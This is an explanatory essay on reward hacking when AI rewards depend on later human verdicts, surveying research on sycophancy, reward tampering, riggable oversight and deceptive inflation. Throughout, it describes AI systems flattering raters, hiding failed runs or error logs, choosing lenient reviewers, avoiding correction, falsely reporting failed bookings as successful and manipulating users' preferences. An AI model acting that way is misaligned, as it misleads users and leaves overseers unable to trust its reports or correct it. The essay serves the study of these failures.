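# Independence of the resolver when AI rewards depend on later human judgment

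## What does it mean for a reward to depend on later judgment?

Many AI systems get their reward or grade from a verdict someone gives after the system has acted. For example, a user rates an answer, a panel reviews a project, or an official declares whether a forecast event happened. This works as long as the verdict reflects the quality of the work. If the system can influence the verdict in other ways, such as by flattering the user or hiding a failed experiment from the panel, it can earn a high reward for poor work, and training will reinforce whatever behaviour earned it.

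In reinforcement learning, an AI system, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for a chatbot. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

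The horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the verdict that rewards it. It limits which kinds of influence an agent can learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an agent that optimises over fewer than N steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes N steps to carry out. But some influence, such as their example of clickbait, needs only one step.

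The algorithm has no access to what the designers wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. *REALab* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction between a true reward function and a feedback function, and adds that human preferences can themselves be influenced. Training raises the observed reward. Whether it also raises the intended reward depends on what connects the two, which in the cases considered here is a person's judgment.

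### Resolver, verdict, source and criteria

Most of the terms defined here come from forecasting, where someone "resolves" a question once the answer is known. The resolver is the person, institution or program that judges the outcome, and the verdict is the resolver's decision, such as a score, an approval, or a yes or no. The resolution source is the evidence the resolver relies on, such as a sensor reading, an official statistic or a news report. The resolution criteria are the rules, fixed beforehand, for reaching a verdict from the evidence. The evaluated system is the AI system whose reward or grade depends on the verdict.

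When a user rates a chatbot, the user is the resolver, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the verdict, and the resolution source is little more than the conversation on the screen. There are no written criteria, and the horizon is about a minute. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update combined several changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company had also tested the model on a small group of users before launch, and they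 liked it. That test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching the fault.

Suppose an AI agent spends six months on a research project and a panel of scientists judges the result. The panel is the resolver, its score is the verdict, and the criteria are a rubric the panel agreed on at the start. The resolution source is the final report, the data and the laboratory records, which is awkward because the agent produced most of these itself. The horizon, from the first action to the score, is thousands of steps long.

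In forecasting, by contrast, an agent might state in January the probability that a central bank will cut its interest rate by the end of June. In July a program reads the bank's published decisions (the resolution source), applies the wording of the question (the criteria), and records yes or no. The agent's score depends on how close its probability was to that answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI training should aim at, explains why this arrangement is harder to exploit than a rating. A system can win over a rater by producing whatever the rater likes, but that doesn't work when the score depends on an outcome. It can still exploit the gap between the outcome and its measurement, but that gap is narrower. The paper also recommends setting the metric before the system produces any output.

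A resolver is independent to the extent that the evaluated party can affect the verdict only through the quality of the work. The user's rating has little independence, while the verdict on the forecast has much more, at least while the agent cannot influence the central bank.

### Legitimate influence and influence on the verdict alone

An agent ought to influence its verdict by doing better work, since it would learn nothing from the reward if better work brought no better verdict. Giving the resolver true information is also legitimate, even though it changes the verdict without changing the work. For example, a panel that overlooked a control experiment will reach a more accurate score once the agent points it out. A rough way to distinguish informing the resolver from merely influencing the verdict is to ask how the same conduct would affect the score of bad work. Opening the data files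 raises the score of a sound project and lowers the score of a faulty one, while flattery raises the score of both.

That test is already hard to apply to statements that are true but selective. For example, an agent can report only the best six of its forty results without writing anything false. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, treats this as deception and lists selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to create a false impression.

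The line is hardest to draw for persuasion, because argument is a normal way both to inform a judge and to mislead one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that many researchers would accept. Rational persuasion supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason. Coercion forcibly restricts the listener's options. Anthropic draws a similar boundary and adds that influence is suspect if the system would not be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would resent it on finding out. Anthropic also concedes that the question "can get ethically complicated".

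*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses rationality misses cases. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. On the other hand, believing what somebody tells you often involves no conscious reasoning, yet ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation. Rules of thumb cause similar trouble. A reviewer who trusts tidy reports is reasonable as long as tidy reports tend to come from careful work. Once an agent learns to produce tidy reports without careful work, the same habit becomes a weakness.

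A formula also cannot settle the matter from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. After it has changed him, he rates further exposure at +100, so a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Most people find this objectionable. But the same numbers also fit cases in which the influence looks welcome, and the mathematics does not distinguish between them. For example, one could replace Bob with a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics.

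People influenced by an AI may not notice the influence, and noticing it may not help them resist. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant changed what people did while their evaluations of the assistant stayed stable. Participants whose assistant drew on their personal context reported feeling more influenced, but this awareness did not appear to protect them. Counting suspicious phrases in the AI's output is not a reliable way to detect influence either. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation, and warns that training on human feedback may reward it.

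The difficulty is somewhat smaller for a resolver than for persuasion in general, because there is usually a standard outside the conversation. Code can be run, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. One can then check whether the verdict still tracks quality without judging the ethics of a particular argument. Chatbot ratings often lack such a standard. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up content and would say so, but whether the assistant served her well depends on whether one goes by her original preferences or her later ones.

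### Five routes of influence

Below, "tampering" means changing the verdict by acting on the record, the source, the criteria or the resolver instead of on the task. (Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" more narrowly and exclude merely exploiting a badly designed reward.) An agent can tamper in five ways.

1. It can alter the record, meaning the traces of its own work. A research agent might delete the logs of failed runs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list the rewriting of tests and the exploitation of logging systems among the known patterns for agents that write code.

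2. It can alter the resolution source, so that an honest resolver works from false evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. For a forecasting agent the equivalent would be to plant a news report.

3. It can persuade or pressure the resolver. Chatbots may learn to win over the people who compare their answers by flattery, an air of authority or the hiding of information, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. Threats and bribes belong here too. No hostility is necessary: in the theoretical model of *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the competing systems have no aim of misleading the evaluator and gain only by being selected, yet the system that lacks the relevant information still produces falsehoods in order to be chosen.

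4. It can choose or replace the resolver. An agent with a say in who reviews its project could propose lenient reviewers, or time its submission for when the strict one is away. Where the resolver is a program, replacement can be literal. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs one of its own, which swaps its reward function for one that always pays the maximum.

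5. It can change the criteria. In a small grid world that Everitt and colleagues use throughout their paper, the task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Two tiles on the floor control how much each object is worth. The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to step on the tiles until rocks count as much as diamonds, and then deliver both. A research agent could do something similar in a progress meeting, by talking the panel into a softer definition of success.

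The routes overlap in practice. A forged laboratory notebook is part of the record and, for the panel, also part of the source. The route an agent takes still matters, because a defence against one can be useless against another. For example, locking the log files does not stop an agent from flattering a reviewer, and a reviewer who resists flattery will still approve a forged measurement.

An agent that makes forecasts can also raise its score by causing the event it predicted, without tampering with the record, the source, the resolver or the criteria. Suppose that an agent with access to a company's email predicts that a product will ship late, then delays a message to a supplier, and the product ships late as a result. The resolver reads accurate evidence, applies the agreed rules and gives a correct verdict, so the agent gets a high score for a delay it caused. Sometimes publishing a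 forecast is enough to change the odds of the event, an effect researchers call performative prediction.

### Higher reward for worse work

The incentive arises even when the judge is fairly good, as a small calculation with invented figures shows. An agent carries out projects that either succeed or fail, a judge approves or rejects each one, and the agent's reward is the approval.

An honest agent succeeds with probability 0.60. The judge is right 90% of the time, and so approves 90% of the successes and, by mistake, 10% of the failures. The probability of approval is

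0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

A second agent diverts some effort from the project to the report. Its probability of success drops to 0.55. The judge still approves 90% of the successes, but the report is now so convincing that the judge also passes half of the failures:

0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.495 + 0.225 = 0.72.

| | Honest agent | Agent that diverts effort |
|---|---|---|
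| Projects that succeed | 60% | 55% |
| Failures that the judge passes | 10% | 50% |
| Projects that the judge approves | 58% | 72% |
| Approved projects that really succeeded | 93% | 69% |

Reinforcement learning will favour the second agent because its reward is 14 percentage points higher, even though its quality is 5 points lower. Anyone who watches only the approval rate will think the agent has improved. To reach 0.72 honestly, the agent would have to raise its success rate from 0.60 to 0.775, which is probably much harder than writing a better report.

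The diversion would benefit the second agent even if the judge were much less gullible than this. With a success rate of 0.55, the agent matches the honest agent's approval of 0.58 once the judge passes about 19% of failures instead of 10%. Persuading the judge also weakens the incentive to do the work, because each additional percentage point of success now adds 0.4 points of approval instead of 0.8. If the judge passes half of all failures, an agent could let its success rate fall to 0.20 and still match the honest agent's approval.

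## When does an agent gain by influencing whoever judges it?

An agent can raise its chance of approval without changing either the work or the report, if it has a say in who reviews it. Suppose reviewer A would approve a project with probability 0.70 and reviewer B with probability 0.40. An agent that may choose its reviewer picks A and expects 0.70. If a fair coin assigns the reviewer, the agent expects

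0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55,

whichever reviewer it would have picked. The right to choose is therefore worth 15 percentage points. An agent with that right could let its work deteriorate until A approved only 56% of its projects, and it would still do better than an agent that did its best and left the choice to the coin. The lottery doesn't make A any stricter. It only removes the gain from choosing A, so that better work is again the way to a better verdict.

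### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem in general form. The agent in the paper starts without knowing which of several reward functions is correct. It learns this while it acts, and it tries to score well on whichever function it ends up with. A reward function here can be thought of as a resolver's standard, so picking reviewer A means picking A's standard.

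A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An environment μ fully specifies how the world responds to those actions. For each complete history h and reward function R, the learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the correct reward function.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history merely gives evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | η, μ), in which the agent's actions do not appear, such that for every complete history

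P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent can discover the standard but cannot alter it.

A process is *unriggable* if it meets a weaker condition, which concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m onwards, the expected value

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may affect which standard it gets in a particular case, but it cannot push the average towards the standard it finds easiest.

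Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent what career to follow and takes the answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses the career by choosing the parent. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, however, because in a world where the parents disagree, the correct career depends on which of them the child asked and is not settled by any fact about the world.

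Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a standard that the environment fixes has the same expected value whatever the agent does. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of environments is large enough, there is always an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This equivalent process can be artificial. For the child with the coin-tossing parents, it uses standards such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an unriggable process teaches the agent anything sensible.

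Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the point if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A review lottery could fail in a similar way. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either a chemistry project with a chemist as reviewer or a physics project with a physicist. If the agent can swap the reviewers, each still has a 50% chance of selection, but every project goes to someone who is likely to miss its errors. A sound lottery has to stop the agent from changing either the reviewers' odds of selection or which project each reviewer is matched with.

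Riggable processes are worse, because the agent may give up reward to rig them. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and that asking the mother loses 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. It has then sacrificed a point under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a certain sacrifice if the process is unriggable, and that any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. In the extreme case, the agent reviews its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that inflating the grade then strictly dominates an honest attempt at the task.

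An agent may also avoid the resolver altogether. Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example as a small grid world in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother's opinion is the true standard. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it could count half the banker's reward, so it went straight for the money and earned 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the true standard. Going for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9 by the true standard. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he stood nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, while asking her would have earned 5.0. A research agent that keeps postponing a review it would probably fail is in much the same position as the agent that never asked.

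Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on a hypothetical. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the function itself. If it is told to maximise what someone *would have* written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by forging the note. For the two reviewers, this would mean using the one whom the office would have assigned if the agent had made no request. This approach is less flexible, however. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and most real oversight is of this kind because people revise their standards as they see results.

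### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The definitions above apply to a process as a whole. Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to find where in a process the incentive arises. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. In their terms, the agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the observed reward.

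When a panel will score an agent's research project, the diagram has two paths from the agent's action to the score. One goes through the quality of the work, and the other through the panel's opinion of the agent. Designers want the agent to affect its score only through the quality of its work. If the second path is absent, the agent cannot gain by changing the panel's opinion. If it is present, the agent may gain, but the diagram does not prove that it will, because the panel might ignore flattery.

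If every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. An agent does this when it asks a user what she wants.

Everitt and colleagues use these rules to test several designs that remove the path through the reward process.

In *current reward function optimisation*, the agent evaluates imagined futures with its current reward function, so it gains nothing directly by installing a more generous one. But an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour may protect the current one from correction. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and a user can correct it. An agent with this foresight avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all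 its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Designers must then specify how feedback relates to intention, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. A *counterfactual* agent instead infers which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that hypothetical world. Neither design prevents the agent from seeking information by unpleasant means, such as the forceful interrogation of the user that Everitt and colleagues mention.

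Other designs deal with false evidence. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera changes what the camera shows, but not necessarily its own model of the world. If the reward depends on that model, and the reward function can interpret it correctly, the agent gains nothing from the picture. A reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can also work in principle, but its simplest form rewards only one exact sequence of behaviour, which the designers could have programmed directly.

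One easily overlooked assumption behind these results is that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others can see the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The designs also don't fix a reward that was badly specified in the first place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats several of these designs, along with decoupled approval, as related ways to remove an incentive for control. In decoupled approval, feedback concerns an action other than the one the agent took.

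Counterfactual designs are easier to implement when the resolver is a program, because a computer can apply an earlier reward function to a later plan. With human resolvers, these designs are at best an approximation, because a panel of scientists cannot reliably say what it would have concluded if the agent had never spoken to it.

### A resolver who sees only part of the work

A resolver can still reward bad conduct if much of it is out of sight, even when nobody has flattered or replaced them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, and tends to favour the attempt that seems better under that belief. Training therefore maximises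 how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver and stopping is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails to install and the log shows the error, the result is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r ≥ 0 measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

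A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Let p be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The log then looks worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r).

Hiding pays if this is more than −4, the value of a visible failure, which is the case whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r).

If the evaluator has no particular dislike of concealment (r = 0), the agent gains by hiding at any level of suspicion below 100%. With r = 5, suspicion above 50% is enough to deter the agent.

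Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and p is 0.5. An agent that logs its errors averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its average looks the same to the evaluator. If the agent suppresses errors, its failures look worth −2 but are worth −5, so its average appears to be 4.5 but is actually 3.0. Training on the evaluator's choices therefore favours suppression.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In the opposite fault, *overjustification*, the agent corrects an underestimate at the expense of the task. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both faults to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with the example of a child who has to clean the house. The child might sweep dirt under the furniture, which is deceptive inflation. He might also overjustify his work by carrying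 the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him, which takes longer and disturbs their television. By the paper's central theorem, if each state of the world always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If installing CUDA will probably fail, the agent may do best to install only the driver. But a suspicious evaluator may take this for a hidden failure, so training pushes the agent to attempt the CUDA installation in full view. Appearances would match the facts if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent follows and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic.

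They also tried telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and believe. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary training chose badly. It failed in the fourth. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the evaluator values each case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

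A resolver who makes no mistakes during training may still not be enough to ensure that a system is honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a system that receives weather readings and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check answers about temperature or rainfall but have no measurement of sunshine. An honest system would give its best estimate, while another might give whatever answer the evaluators would accept as true. Both give the same answers and earn the same reward until the evaluators are wrong, which may not happen until after training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The honest system may still be the likelier result, and the theorem does not cover methods that examine the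 system's internal workings.

### A resolver whose preferences change

In Lang's model the evaluator may be ignorant but always wants the same things. Carroll and colleagues let those wants change. To the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions move an agent from one state to another, they add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get a different score after θ changes.

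To determine whether the agent influenced the person, Carroll and colleagues compare the course of θ with the course it would have taken if the agent had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes θ depart from that baseline.

A longer horizon can give an agent an incentive to influence the person who judges it. In Bob's case, the system gains by converting him to conspiracy theories only if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than any the agent could get without it, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change. Short horizons can also be a problem, because clickbait earns reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, and only an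 agent with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it.

If a person's preferences can change, designers have to decide whether to use the person's evaluation from before, during or after the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Besides the example of Bob, they use one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue poetry.

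| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later ratings repay the early loss |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts Bob even with a horizon of one step, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system resists later changes of mind; it also makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, although he now dislikes it |
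| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot aim for any improvement on that development, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often only inaction, or something close to it, satisfies the constraint |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The system still offers clickbait, and is less capable |
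| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | The designers must decide which is correct, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of these. It considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every possible version of the person rates them at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, it picks one that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome. But Bob's two versions disagree completely about conspiracy theories, so the system may do nothing.

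*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this result to suggest that caution is not enough. It argues that the criterion becomes trivial without some standard for judging changes in preference, and that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a similar view from Kanwal and Tran, who see alignment as regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that judging these changes is hard to avoid, since a tutor or therapy chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would be useless.

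On one view, most chatbot training resembles the final reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. Criteria written in advance work more like the initial or privileged reward. They keep a panel from being persuaded to adopt a softer standard, but they also stop it from using what it has legitimately learned since. That restriction probably matters little for a rubric about whether an experiment replicates, but it could matter a lot for an assistant that serves one person for many years.

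### Influence that no agent planned

Much of this theory describes an optimal agent. Armstrong and colleagues assume that theirs knows the relevant causal structure and probabilities, and Everitt and colleagues note that the incentives they find matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. But a system that does not reason about its resolver can still be unsafe. The agents in Armstrong's grid world learned to avoid the question by trial and error. The definition of deception in Lang's paper depends only on what behaviour the training has favoured, and Emmons told Filan that it is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes".

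Selection can spread behavior that influences the judge even if no agent plans it or has any notion of a judge. Take the two agents from the earlier example, with approval rates of 58% and 72%. Suppose a tenth of a population of agents happens to write the overly convincing reports that earn 72%, and that in each round of training agents multiply in proportion to their approval. The ratio of convincing writers to honest ones then grows by a factor of 0.72 / 0.58, or about 1.24, each round. After eleven rounds the convincing writers are in the majority, and after twenty they make up 89% of the population.

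Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a subtler case, in which each learner considers only the present but the training procedure around it also takes the future into account. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would, with enough training, pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

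One of their tests asks a learner to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable at the next step and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary training led to the intended guesses. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then gave the wrong guess, because those that had made their later predictions easier were more likely to be copied. In a simulated news service, the same procedure produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and further.

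Developers run an outer loop of this kind when they choose between versions of a chatbot by how much users like them, even if each version was trained only on single answers. OpenAI made such a choice when it tested its GPT-4o update on a small group of users. Giving an agent a short horizon is therefore little protection if developers select between agents over a long one.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed one copy would not be there to benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. The equivalent for an agent under review would be to rotate its reviewers, so that it gains nothing later from making one of them more lenient.

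## Do trained AI systems learn to influence their judges?

In experiments, training has taught AI models to influence their judges when the judges were easy enough to fool. There is much less evidence that this happens in ordinary deployment, where outsiders rarely know what the training rewarded. The first two demonstrations in language models date from 2024, one with human evaluators and the other with simulated users.

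### Human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for it. In the second, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

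Asking people to score every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used cheaper stand-ins for human judgment. For the reading task, they used two reward models, which predict how a person would rate an answer. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

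Human evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Human verdicts that were wrong |
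|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance after training. The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each case made more errors on the trained model's work, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. The students even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

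The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator thought of. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage this. A method that examines a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected a deliberately sabotaged model, but did little better than chance on this one.

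Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted increased far less than under the stand-in rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The reading task is harder to interpret because the correct reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, so some of the improvement on that task may come from worse arguments rather than greater honesty.

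Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. Under these conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

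In the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, the critics then restored the full passages and switched to a newer base model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original decline.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained, but it is in doubt whether a well-run training process would produce such models. The programming result is probably more reliable. The software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in that case, and a limit on program length may have favoured dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version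 of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replies in the same post that many companies cut long texts during training because they lack computing power, and that the team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poorly informed judges, who are common, but it gives less support to the paper's claim to have used standard practice, because the paper did not mention these choices.

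### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot usually has little information about a paid evaluator, but a user who rates it has just been talking to it and may have told it a lot about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such user ratings.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and started again. There were four kinds of conversation:

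- Users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement for a harmful habit.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- Users wondered whether to try something risky.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The booking assistant, for example, learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the agent in Lang's model that hides its error messages. A user who rated the assistant after arriving at the hotel would presumably give it a lower rating. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

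At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval by harmful means. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers mixed in users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the other 98% appropriately. It could distinguish the two groups by their profiles, so it could get the most reward by treating them differently.

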